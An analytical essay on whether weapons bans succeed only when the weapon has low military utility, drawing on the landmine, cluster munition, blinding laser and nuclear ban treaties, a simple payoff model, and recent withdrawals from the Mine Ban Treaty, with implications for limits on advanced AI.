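# Low military utility as a precondition for successful weapons bans

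## The weapons bans and the claim about military utility

Between 1995 and 2017, groups of governments concluded treaties against four kinds of weapon: lasers built to blind, anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. More than half of the world's states belong to each of the first three treaties, and many of those states destroyed large stocks of mines or cluster bombs to comply. The nuclear weapons treaty has 75 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. A common explanation for the difference is that governments give up only the weapons they can do without. If that is right, many governments would presumably be slow to accept tight limits on artificial intelligence (AI), because they expect a great deal from it.

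### The four treaties

The treaty on blinding lasers is a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework for separate agreements on particular weapons. It forbids parties to use lasers designed to blind people permanently or to transfer them to anyone, but it does not forbid owning them. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts 109 parties to the protocol in July 2023 and cites it as an example of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. Only parties to the CCW can join the protocol. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Indonesia are among the countries that UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* does not list as parties to the CCW, so they are outside the protocol too.

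An anti-personnel mine is set off by its victim, usually by being stepped on. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention) forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines, and requires parties to destroy the ones they have and to help victims. It had 166 parties before five European states decided to leave, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Those five have since left and Lebanon joined in May 2026, leaving 162 parties. Parties have destroyed over 53 million mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and the two Koreas never joined.

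A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to go off on landing and can kill people years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions. It has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. The Convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists 18 states outside the treaty that still make the weapon or reserve the right to. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Iran, Ukraine and both Koreas. Türkiye is also listed, but objects that its production has ceased. In March 2025, Lithuania left the convention, becoming the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapon.

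The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the widest terms of the four. It forbids developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) lists 75 parties and a further 26 signatories. All nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) remain outside the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) also counts 33 "umbrella" states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence. Twenty-nine of them are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026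 with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence.

The treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons belong to humanitarian disarmament, a movement that seeks to ban weapons because of the harm they do to people. It works through coalitions of willing states and campaign groups. The two superpowers, by contrast, ran Cold War arms control mainly to keep their nuclear rivalry stable.

### Whom a treaty binds, and what it takes away

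A treaty's specific prohibitions bind only the states that have ratified it, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Humanitarian Arms Control I* explains. General rules of war apply to everyone, and they forbid armies to attack civilians and soldiers without distinction or to use weapons that cause needless suffering. But these rules name no particular weapon, and states often disagree about which weapons violate them. A state that signs a treaty without ratifying it promises little more than not to undermine it, and states that have ratified can leave after giving notice. Most of the world can therefore sign up to a ban while every owner of the weapon stays legally free to keep it. This is true of the nuclear ban, which has 101 of the world's 197 states as parties or signatories.

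Treaties also differ in how much they restrict the states that join. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life cycle they apply to. Some try to keep states from getting the underlying technology. Bans in the strict sense allow the technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Other treaties allow production but limit the number of weapons, and some only regulate how states may use the weapon in war.

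How much a state gives up depends heavily on the type of restriction. Under a cap, it keeps the weapon. Under a rule on use, it can keep the weapon in storage and bring it out if the rule collapses or an enemy breaks the rule first. A ban on possession removes that fallback, because a state that has destroyed its stock and closed the factory needs time to rebuild. Cheating on a possession ban can also be harder to detect, since a stockpile can sit in a warehouse for years, while using a weapon leaves evidence on the battlefield.

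The ICRC, the Red Cross body that watches over the laws of war, describes the mine and cluster munition treaties as going beyond regulation because they ban production, transfer and stockpiling as well as use. The laser protocol covers only use and transfer. People routinely list it with the other bans, which is harmless for most purposes, but it required less of the states that joined.

### The argument from utility

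Military utility here means what a weapon adds to a state's ability to fight or deter, compared with the best alternative the state would have without it.

1. The bans that succeeded covered weapons of little military utility.
2. The ban on a weapon of very great utility, the nuclear weapon, has won over no possessor, that is, no state that holds it.
3. So low utility is a precondition for a successful ban.
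4. Advanced AI promises very large economic and strategic gains.
5. So states will not accept comparable limits on advanced AI.

The historical half of this claim has serious support. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who studied past attempts at arms control separately, both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether control succeeds. Crootof adds that states are most reluctant to give up a weapon that is their only means of doing some job. In *Changing History*, the political scientist Jennifer Erickson recounts how campaigners against landmines brought in retired military leaders to argue that the mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. She thinks this low value, together with the treaty's popularity, helps to explain why the big powers that disliked the treaty did not try very hard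 to block it. But the landmine case does not fit step 1 neatly, because the United States saw continuing strategic value in mines, asked for exceptions, and stayed out of the treaty when it got none.

The inference from steps 1 and 2 to step 3 is weaker. Nuclear weapons are the only very useful weapon in the comparison, and they differ from landmines in many ways besides usefulness. For example, nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas armies all over the world used mines. A single case cannot show which of these differences kept the nuclear-armed states from joining a ban.

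Step 5 has a gap because the first three steps are about military utility, while much of what states hope to gain from AI is economic. To reach its conclusion, the argument must account for everything a state believes it would lose by giving up a technology, and show from history that states weigh those losses as they weigh the loss of a weapon. "Comparable limits" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a ban on building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or a rule against one specified use. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military applications of AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular applications may be feasible. That view is consistent with the first four steps.

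### A strong version and a weak one

Step 3 as written is the strong version of the claim, that no ban succeeds unless the weapon has low military utility. One clear counterexample would refute it: a weapon that its possessors rated highly and had no good alternative to, but gave up by agreement and did without. A useless weapon that was never banned would not refute it, because the claim is that low utility is necessary for a successful ban, not that it is sufficient.

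Scharre and Lamberth write that most successful bans have been against weapons that are "not particularly effective", but they call it oversimplified to conclude that no weapon with military value can be banned. They count the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful agreements, despite violations. Whether those weapons were really useful to the states that gave them up is disputed, and the answer affects whether these bans are evidence against the claim.

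They also write that a state deciding about a ban weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to stop its adversaries from using it. High utility strengthens both wishes, so it can also give the state a reason to support a ban. The strong version of the claim holds only if the wish to keep the weapon is always stronger, and it is not obvious why it would be when a treaty would also bind the state's adversaries.

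The weak version says only that low utility makes a successful ban more likely, so a single counterexample does not refute it. Refuting it requires comparing many attempts at control, including the failures. It would count against the claim if attempts to control useful weapons had succeeded about as often as other attempts, or if the effect of utility disappeared among attempts that were alike in other respects, such as how many states had to agree or how easily they could check on one another. The four treaties cannot settle this because there are too few of them and the sample omits attempts that failed before reaching a treaty.

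Either version is worth testing only if a weapon's utility is estimated independently of whether the ban succeeded. Inferring that mines were of little use because so many states gave them up makes the claim true by definition. Better evidence would be what armed forces bought, trained with and planned around before the campaign began, and what they use when a war is going badly.

If the strong version is true, and if the gap between military utility and total cost can be closed, step 5 follows and there is little point in negotiating over AI. The weak version supports only the much more modest conclusion that the odds are worse than they were for landmines, and it does not settle how much other conditions could improve them.

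### What counts as success

Both versions use the word "succeed", which can mean at least four different things: states adopt a treaty, states that have the weapon join it, behaviour changes, or the change lasts through a crisis.

Adoption means that states agree on a text and enough of them ratify it to bring it into force. All four treaties meet this test, but how much that tells us depends on which states negotiated the treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any member could have stopped the laser protocol. When the same forum failed to agree on a total ban on landmines in 1996, Canada invited the governments that favoured one to negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule. A treaty made that way is evidence of what the willing states want, but it tells us very little about the others.

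The second measure covers possessors, meaning states that hold the weapon when a ban is under negotiation or in force. According to the cluster munition treaty's own records, 41 of its 112 parties had stockpiles to destroy, and all 41 have destroyed them, nearly 1.5 million munitions in total. The 18 producers remain outside the treaty. Counting states may give a different impression from counting weapons when the largest arsenals belong to states that stay out. The measure hardly works for blinding lasers, because the ban came before the weapon had spread.

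Scharre and Lamberth count a ban as successful if it changes behaviour, so that states hold back in developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon. They add that success is often partial and sometimes temporary. Erickson finds that many of the powerful states outside the Mine Ban Treaty have generally complied with it anyway. Others have not, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty* reports extensive use of mines by Russia and Myanmar. The difference between members and non-members is clearer for cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any party since 2008, while Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Thailand and Myanmar, all non-parties, used them in the year to mid-2026. It is hard to know what would have happened without the treaty. Seventy-one parties had no stockpiles to destroy,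 and joining did not change the behaviour of any state that would never have used the weapon anyway.

The last measure is whether restraint holds when a party faces war, or a serious threat of it, and the weapon starts to look more valuable than it did at signing. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. This is the most demanding of the four measures and the most informative about utility, because a party that made its promise in peacetime may have given up very little.

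The argument from utility is most persuasive when the measure of success changes between its first two steps. If adopting a treaty counts as success, the landmine and nuclear bans both succeeded, and the nuclear ban is a counterexample to the strong version of the argument. If success requires states that possess the weapons to join, the nuclear ban failed completely, but the landmine and cluster munition bans succeeded only in part, since the United States, Russia and China are outside both.

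## What military utility means and how it enters a state's decision

The word "useful" is ambiguous, as is "succeed". A minefield may stop attackers very well even though the army could do nearly as well without it. Anyone who claims that states give up only useless weapons has to say whether such a mine counts as useless, and the historical record looks quite different depending on the answer.

### Useful compared with what, and to whom

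*Military utility* (Andersson, Bang and colleagues, 2015) defines a system's utility, for defence planners, relative to a particular military actor and context. Under this definition, utility depends on how effective the system is, how well it suits the rest of the actor's forces, and whether the actor can afford it. So it makes little sense to ask how useful landmines are in general, since they may be very useful to one army and a nuisance to another.

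How much a state loses by giving up a weapon can depend heavily on the best alternative. Suppose a minefield would delay an attack by six hours, and lawful obstacles covered by artillery would delay it by five. The minefield is highly effective, but giving it up would shorten the delay by only one hour. If the lawful obstacles would hold the attackers for thirty minutes, giving up the same minefield would shorten the delay by five and a half hours.

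Crootof (2015), who reviewed past bans to judge the prospects of one on autonomous weapons, lists a weapon's ineffectiveness and the existence of other means to the same end as separate traits that help a ban succeed. Her example is the blinding laser. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) explains that a laser that permanently blinds enemy troops may well be effective, but is not uniquely effective, since a laser that temporarily dazzles them can often do the same job.

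*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) makes a similar comparison between gas and fire. On Watts's account, gas did have a use because, like fire, it can reach soldiers deep inside fortifications. But gas is expensive and slow to act, it lingers, and it can blow back on the army that released it, so Watts judges it far inferior to portable flame weapons. States have banned gas, while flame weapons remain lawful against enemy troops.

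States differ in how good their alternatives to a weapon are. Crootof reports that many people attribute the bans on chemical and biological weapons to powerful states having little use for them, especially compared with their newer weapons. A poor state without those newer weapons would lose more by agreeing to the same bans.

A weapon's military utility also depends on a state's borders and enemies. On 18 March 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). The next day, Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, replied that such weapons "have no place in modern warfare" (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania,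 and Poland*, 2025). When Finland announced that it would leave too, Eide told Fouche, a Reuters reporter, that Norway's defence would not suffer without mines because the country had bought very advanced systems that could attack from land, air and sea. Norway also borders Russia, for about 200 kilometres in the far north, while Finland's border with Russia is nearly 1,300 kilometres long (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Norway or Finland may have misjudged the weapon, but both may also have judged it correctly for their own circumstances.

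Governments act on what they believe about a weapon, and they may be wrong. Watts notes that it has been highly debatable for some time whether nuclear weapons could still win a war between nuclear powers. The states that have them remain committed to them anyway, as war-winning weapons or as the only effective deterrent. To explain why a state refuses a ban, one therefore needs to know how useful it believes the weapon is. The weapon's actual utility matters when judging whether the refusal was sensible.

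The belief about a weapon's utility also has to cover the future, since a treaty is meant to last. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or by similar new methods for five years. They renewed the declaration in 1907, but Watts records that France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the first version, did not ratify the second. By then aeroplanes had been invented. Crootof suspects that the 1907 text would have won more support if it had covered balloons alone. The clause on new methods had required states to give up almost nothing in 1899, because nobody yet had an aeroplane.

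A weapon can have value even for a state that does not own it and has no firm plan to buy it. The four defence ministers asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice"; they did not write that their armies needed mines at once. The value of keeping this option open is hard to measure because it may not show up in what an army buys or trains with.

### How three studies rank it

Watts asks why states have accepted rules on some weapons and resisted them on others, and he names six criteria. The first is effectiveness, which he says "may be" the most important. He divides it into access, the power to reach enemies who were previously out of reach, and dominance, the power to decide a battle or a war. States have rarely given up a weapon that offers much of either. They also resist banning weapons they have already deployed widely, although they have sometimes agreed to rules on how to use them.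 Disruptiveness, the capacity to overturn an existing military or social order, is another strong sign that states will resist rules on a weapon.

Watts also considers what he calls medical compatibility. Weapons whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat tend to escape regulation, whereas states readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Notoriety, or public disgust, makes regulation easier, and he thinks patient campaigning made landmines notorious enough to be regulated despite their wide deployment and effectiveness. He finds a mixed record on novelty, since states accepted early limits on bombing and gas but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons.

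Crootof considers only bans, and she counts a ban as successful only if states enact it and it limits the weapon's use. Two of her eight traits are that the weapon causes needless suffering and that it cannot be directed at soldiers rather than civilians. She doubts that legal arguments about suffering help much, since campaigners make them about nearly every weapon. Two more traits, already mentioned, are the weapon's ineffectiveness and the availability of other means. The remaining four are a clear and narrow prohibition, an earlier rule on the same or a similar weapon, public concern, and sufficient commitment from states.

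Crootof also quotes M. W. Royse, who concluded in a 1928 work on the Hague conferences that the more effective a weapon is, the less the law tends to restrict it. This is very close to the strong version of the utility claim. Crootof thinks recent practice supports Royse's conclusion to some degree, but she rejects the further claim that effective weapons can never be banned. Her main counterexample is chemical weapons.

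Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists and reorganise them around two questions. The first is desirability, or whether states want control at all. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, danger to civilians, and threats to stability or to the political order. In Scharre and Lamberth's example, nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but they are uniquely effective, and the states that possess them have kept them. Most states have given up chemical weapons, which are much less decisive.

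The other question is feasibility, which depends on whether the agreement makes clear what it forbids, whether states can comply with it in practice, whether they can verify one another's compliance, and how many states must take part. Control is most likely to succeed when desirability and feasibility are both high. Military value is, in their view, the most important influence on desirability, but high military value does not automatically rule out a ban.

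Their division complicates the use of failed bans as evidence about utility. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to limit what submarines and bombers could attack. Those weapons were certainly useful, but Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the failure to the practical difficulty of keeping to the limits in war. A weapon's usefulness is therefore only one possible reason for the collapse of a limit on it.

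All three studies find that states keep effective weapons, especially those that nothing else can replace, but none presents this as an absolute rule. Watts acknowledges that political, cultural or religious factors may outweigh any characteristic of the weapon itself. He adds that it may be possible to limit a weapon's use even when it is hard to ban.

Scharre and Lamberth write that Watts and Crootof both rank effectiveness as arguably the top factor. That is a fair summary of Watts. Crootof, however, says in a note that she does not discuss how much weight each of her traits should carry, and she calls state commitment the best indicator of success. That trait does not explain much, because a ban to which the relevant states are firmly committed has already overcome most of its difficulties. Still, Crootof finds that most failed bans concerned weapons that were extremely effective and,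 at the time, unique in what they could do, so the summary is not far from her view.

The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. They draw on much the same cases, including the crossbow, the submarine, poison gas, landmines and blinding lasers, and Scharre and Lamberth built on the other two studies. Also, no one rated the weapons' effectiveness without already knowing which bans had succeeded.

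Chemical weapons illustrate this problem. Watts writes that they never seemed to offer enough advantage to count as effective, while Crootof writes that they have proved their utility in many situations. Scharre and Lamberth mostly agree with Crootof, and point out that the threat of gas alone forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. While this disagreement lasts, the gas ban is weak evidence for or against any rule about whether useful weapons can be banned.

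### A small model of the decision

The simple model below illustrates how these factors can combine, using invented numbers that do not describe any real weapon. Its basic idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which studied either-or choices in which each person's result depends on what the others choose. Schelling separated the effect of a person's own choice from the effect of everyone else's.

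Consider a state deciding whether to give up a weapon that its rivals also have. Three quantities matter:

- *b* is the cost of renunciation. It includes the weapon's military utility to the state, and anything else the state would lose, such as export income.
- *g* is the gain when rivals also renounce, because the state no longer has to face the weapon.
- *h* is the gain from joining whatever others do. It might consist of money saved, civilians spared, or a better reputation with allies and voters.

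The state's payoff is zero if nobody gives up the weapon, *h* − *b* if it renounces alone, and *h* + *g* − *b* if its rivals renounce with it. When *h* is greater than *b*, the state gives up the weapon whatever its rivals do (unilateral renunciation). When *b* is greater than *h* but less than *h* + *g*, the state would gain from renouncing only if its rivals did too, so it accepts only reciprocal restraint. When *b* is greater than *h* + *g*, it refuses even a mutual ban.

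| *b* | *g* | *h* | Result if it renounces alone | Result if rivals renounce too | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | +1 | +2 | Unilateral renunciation |
| 10 | 12 | 3 | −7 | +5 | Reciprocal restraint only |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | −7 | −3 | Refusal |

The state loses the same amount by giving up the weapon in each of the last two rows. Its decision changes because it has much more to fear from the weapon in its rivals' hands in one case than in the other. Low military utility is therefore necessary for unilateral renunciation, where the whole loss has to be smaller than *h*, but not for reciprocal restraint. Even for unilateral renunciation, "low" means low compared with *h*, so a state under heavy pressure from allies or voters might give up a weapon of real value.

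States have given up weapons both unilaterally and on condition that others do the same. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the German army unilaterally withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing Germans caught with it. A bayonet without teeth is nearly as good, and the change made German soldiers safer. Crootof notes that the United States also abandoned its biological weapons research unilaterally, after concluding that the weapons had limited military use. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, by contrast, were willing to go without gas only as long as their enemies did. Before the 1925 protocol against gas warfare was ratified, they declared that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it.

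If a weapon becomes twice as powerful for everyone, both *b* and *g* may double. In the middle row, that would give *b* = 20 and *g* = 24, and the state's gain from a mutual ban would rise from 5 to 7 if *h* stayed at 3. For a very useful weapon, *h* hardly matters, so the decision depends on whether the state fears its rivals having the weapon more than it values having the weapon itself.

States will answer that differently. Suppose a new weapon suits a challenger better than it suits the dominant power. The challenger's numbers are those in the last row, and it refuses a ban. For the dominant power, *b* is 4, *g* is 10 and *h* is 3, so a mutual ban would leave it better off by 9. Watts repeatedly finds that powers that owe their position to existing weapons try to outlaw new ones that threaten it, as the submarine threatened Britain's command of the sea, but rarely succeed. A ban both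 sides could accept would need to offer the challenger something else.

The model also changes how the humanitarian treaties look as evidence, because joining a treaty of willing states amounts to unilateral renunciation towards a rival that stays out. The Mine Ban Treaty is a mutual agreement, but Russia, the neighbour that mattered most to Finland, never joined and gave up nothing. For Finland, *g* was therefore close to zero, and membership made sense only as long as *h* exceeded *b*. Polish and Baltic ministers complained that threats had grown since their countries ratified the treaty. In the model, this is a rise in *b* with no Russian concession to offset it.

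Norway's position fits the same inequality with different values. Its advanced weapons keep *b* low, and Eide also told Fouche that he wanted to preserve the global stigma against mines, which belongs in *h*. Lebanon joined the treaty even though it was facing an invasion. Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* stresses the country's decades of harm from mines and unexploded weapons, and a government with that experience may put *h* very high.

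Because states join these treaties without their main rivals, one would expect the treaties to remove mainly weapons of low utility. If they turn out to have done so, that would be much weaker evidence that rivals cannot give up a useful weapon together.

### What the model leaves out

The model adds its three quantities, which assumes that the weapon is worth the same to a state whether or not its rivals have it. Schelling points out that a person may want to carry a gun if everybody else does, but not if the others go unarmed, and he asks whether the same might be true of nations and nuclear weapons. Suppose *b* is 10 while rivals are armed but drops to 2 once they disarm, because the weapon's main purpose was to counter theirs. With *h* at 3, the state would then not want to rearm. Mutual restraint would hold without enforcement once it was in place, and the difficulty would be getting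 every state to disarm at the same time. The opposite can also happen, if the weapon is worth most to a state when no other state has it.

In the model, the rivals also act as a single bloc. When there are several separate rivals, a state's decision depends on how many of them join. Suppose five identical states each have *b* = 10 and *h* = 3, and each gains 3 for every other state that renounces the weapon. Three states that gave it up together would each lose 1 (3 + 6 − 10 = −1), but four would each gain 2 (3 + 9 − 10 = 2), even if the fifth stayed out. But if one rival accounts for nearly all of *g*, the other states cannot make up for its absence. Crootof adds that support can snowball, as more states join because others have. In that case *h* grows with membership, and a state that refused at first might join later even if the weapon has not changed.

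People within a state also differ in their values. ICRC's *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel mines* (2026) reports that members of parliament in Denmark, Norway and Sweden have begun calling for withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, although none of the three was among the five states that announced in 2025 that they would leave. These members presumably put *b* higher than their governments do, or *h* lower. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a weapon already in service may have advocates inside the bureaucracy. A change of minister could therefore change a state's decision even if the weapon and the threat stay the same.

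Finally, the model assumes that nobody cheats, which gives a defender of the strong version a reply. In the middle row of the table, the state gets 5 if everyone renounces, but it would get 12 if its rivals renounced and it secretly kept the weapon. Its rivals, if their numbers are similar, face the same temptation. Schelling treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The temptation equals *b* − *h*, here 7, so it grows with the weapon's utility. High utility might then prevent reciprocal restraint after all, because states that wanted the agreement could not trust one another to keep it. If that is the obstacle, agreements on useful weapons should succeed mainly where rivals can watch each other closely or punish a breach.

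## Anti-personnel landmines: how much states gave up, and why some took them back

Landmines are the usual example of a weapon that governments could easily do without. This can be tested, because many states have had to judge how useful mines are to them twice, first when they joined the Mine Ban Treaty and again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most parties reached the same answer both times, but six states on Russia's border did not.

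### What the mines do and what stayed legal

Anti-personnel mines mainly slow an attack and rarely stop one by themselves. Soldiers who walk into a minefield have to halt, find a path and clear it, often under fire. Defenders also use minefields to steer an attack, so that the easiest way round leads onto ground their guns cover. Anti-personnel mines also protect other obstacles, such as anti-vehicle mines. An anti-vehicle mine normally needs the weight of a truck or tank to explode, so a soldier on foot can walk up to it and lift it out. Placing anti-personnel mines around it makes removing it much more dangerous.

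The treaty covers only mines that explode because a person steps on them, touches them or comes near them. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, even those with an anti-handling device, which explodes when somebody tries to move the mine. This exclusion is a carve-out, meaning a definition that leaves a useful version of the weapon legal, because the device does some of the guarding that anti-personnel mines used to do. An army may also keep directional charges, which spray steel fragments across a path, as long as a soldier decides when to fire them. Other substitutes (lawful means of doing most of the same job) include wire, ditches, artillery and, more recently, small drones.

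Finland's case shows how small the difference between a lawful mine and a banned one can be. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) summarises a study by Anna Savolainen of FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency. She expects the Finnish forces to begin their return to anti-personnel mines by putting tripwires on directional mines they already own. The explosive and the fragments were always lawful. On these weapons, Finland had given up only the tripwire, which lets the mine work with nobody there. Without it, a soldier has to keep watch, ready to fire the mine, for as long as the threat lasts. Losing the tripwire is a small loss for an army with a short front and plenty of troops, but a larger one for a country of under six million people with a very long, forested border.

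### The evidence of the 1990s

The best-known study of the weapon's value from that period is the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), written by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance. He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940, including the Second World War, the Korean and Vietnam wars and the 1991 Gulf War, and looked at how armies had actually used mines rather than at the doctrine in their manuals. A group of military officers from several countries then discussed and endorsed his conclusions.

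Blagden found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Armies had seldom marked and mapped their minefields as doctrine required. A minefield was of little use without constant observation and covering fire, and it restricted the movements of the army that had laid it and injured some of its soldiers. He concluded that the record did not show that the mines were indispensable, though he thought they could be very useful to irregular forces that wanted to harass people indiscriminately.

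This is good evidence that mines were not indispensable, but it does not show that they were of little use. Deciding the outcome of a war is a very demanding standard, and barbed wire would probably fail it too. A review of past wars can hardly measure how much longer mines delay an enemy than the best lawful obstacle would, because it has no matching battles without mines to compare. The ICRC was also calling for a ban by the time it published the study. The finding about bad practice is harder to interpret. A careful army might get more out of mines than the armies in Blagden's sample did, but those armies also had manuals, which the pressure of war made hard to follow.

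In April 1996, fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the Gulf War, published an open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*. They wrote that anti-personnel mines were not essential, given the other weapons available to commanders, and that a ban would be militarily responsible. Campaigners made good use of the letter, but serving officers disagreed. In July 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the regional commanders told Congress that American forces still needed the mines.

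The retired officers were presumably right that the United States could manage without anti-personnel mines. But its army had the best substitutes in the world and could expect to control the air in almost any war, so their letter is weak evidence of what the mines were worth to an army without those advantages.

Even for the United States, the argument was much closer in Korea, and the Pentagon's case for keeping mines rested heavily on it. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the North Korean border, and the United States had around 37,000 troops in the South, facing a far larger North Korean army. The Pentagon argued that mines would slow an invasion while air power and reinforcements arrived. At the treaty negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, American diplomats asked for an exception for Korea and for permission to keep munitions that scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-vehicle ones.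 The other governments refused both requests.

James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded forces in Korea and signed the 1996 letter, disagreed with the Pentagon. He thought the mines had minimal utility even in Korea and would get in the way of an American counterattack. Neither view has been tested in war there. But if mines would delay an attack two hours longer than the alternatives, the extra time would matter very little in most places and possibly a great deal where a capital city of ten million people is an hour's drive behind the front.

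Some better evidence on actual use came too late to affect the negotiations. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined American mine use in the Gulf War. US forces had taken about 2.2 million mines to the region and used roughly 118,000, all designed to self-destruct after a set time. The auditors found no military records showing that these mines had killed or injured Iraqi soldiers, destroyed their equipment or changed their movements. They also found that some commanders had been reluctant to use mines because they feared harming their own troops or slowing their advance.

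That fear is a real drawback, and users of the weapon reported it. The lack of evidence for benefits is less informative than it seems. Nobody may have looked for benefits during a ground war that lasted about 100 hours, and the audit covered anti-vehicle mines as well as anti-personnel ones. More importantly, the Americans were attacking, and mines are mainly useful to the side trying to hold its position.

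### Who joined, and who faced an invasion

If military need decided which states joined the treaty, those outside it should be the ones with a dangerous neighbour. The membership lists in *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the annual report of the campaign coalition against mines and cluster munitions, fit this fairly well. Every state in sub-Saharan Africa is a party, as is every state in the Americas except Cuba and the United States. The states outside are mostly in Asia, the Middle East and the former Soviet Union, and many of them have a hostile neighbour that is also outside, as with India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and Armenia and Azerbaijan.

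Some pairs of hostile states did join, though. Greece and Türkiye ratified on the same day in September 2003. Ethiopia and Eritrea, which fought a border war from 1998 to 2000, are both parties. In the model of the previous section, these states had something to gain that Finland did not, because each could expect its rival to give up mines too. Greece has still not finished destroying its stock, which it should have done by March 2008. ICBL-CMC reports that it only began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, and that the process paused in 2025.

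Finland joined in 2012 with no such bargain. Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, writes that it did so despite an overwhelming belief that its defence doctrine depended on mines, and despite Russia's refusal to take part. He attributes the decision to a broader idea of security that counted a strong and cohesive international community among Finland's vital interests. Finland did soften the loss by postponing its entry from an earlier target of 2006, which gave it time to arrange replacements. But if Majamaa is right about what Finns believed, the government gave up a weapon that the country rated highly in return for benefits that were mostly not military, which counts against the claim that states give up only what they think they can do without.

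By ICBL-CMC's count, 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, which is slightly above the convention's own figure. Most of the other 70 or so parties presumably had nothing to destroy. The campaign estimates that states outside the treaty hold about 45 million mines, of which Russia has some 26 million, Pakistan about 6 million, China and India up to 5 million each, and the United States 3 million. Parties have therefore destroyed more mines than non-parties are thought to hold, but Russia's stock alone is nearly half the number destroyed.

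Counts of mines, however, are a poor measure of what a state gave up, because destroying a million mines it never expected to lay is a smaller loss than destroying ten thousand that were in its war plans. Finland's old stock consisted mainly of 1960s designs, according to an interview with the army's inspector of engineers, Colonel Riku Mikkonen, in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). He adds that mines can keep in storage for more than 50 years, so old mines are not necessarily useless.

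### Behaviour outside the treaty

Most of the states that never joined do not seem to be using antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC found extensive use by Russia and Myanmar between mid-2024 and October 2025, and reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders. These are four of the 31 states then outside the treaty. ICBL-CMC lists twelve non-parties as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines, while the other eight have not renounced production.

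The restraint of states that rejected the treaty could mean that it has made mines shameful even for them, or that most of them are at peace or have weapons they prefer. The two most extensive users, Russia and Myanmar, are both fighting major wars, which suggests that the stigma has little effect when an army thinks it needs the weapon.

Armed groups also find mines useful. ICBL-CMC reports that they used mines in ten countries party to the treaty, and that improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. This is what Blagden's study would suggest. A group without artillery or aircraft has few substitutes for mines, and it can make them in a workshop.

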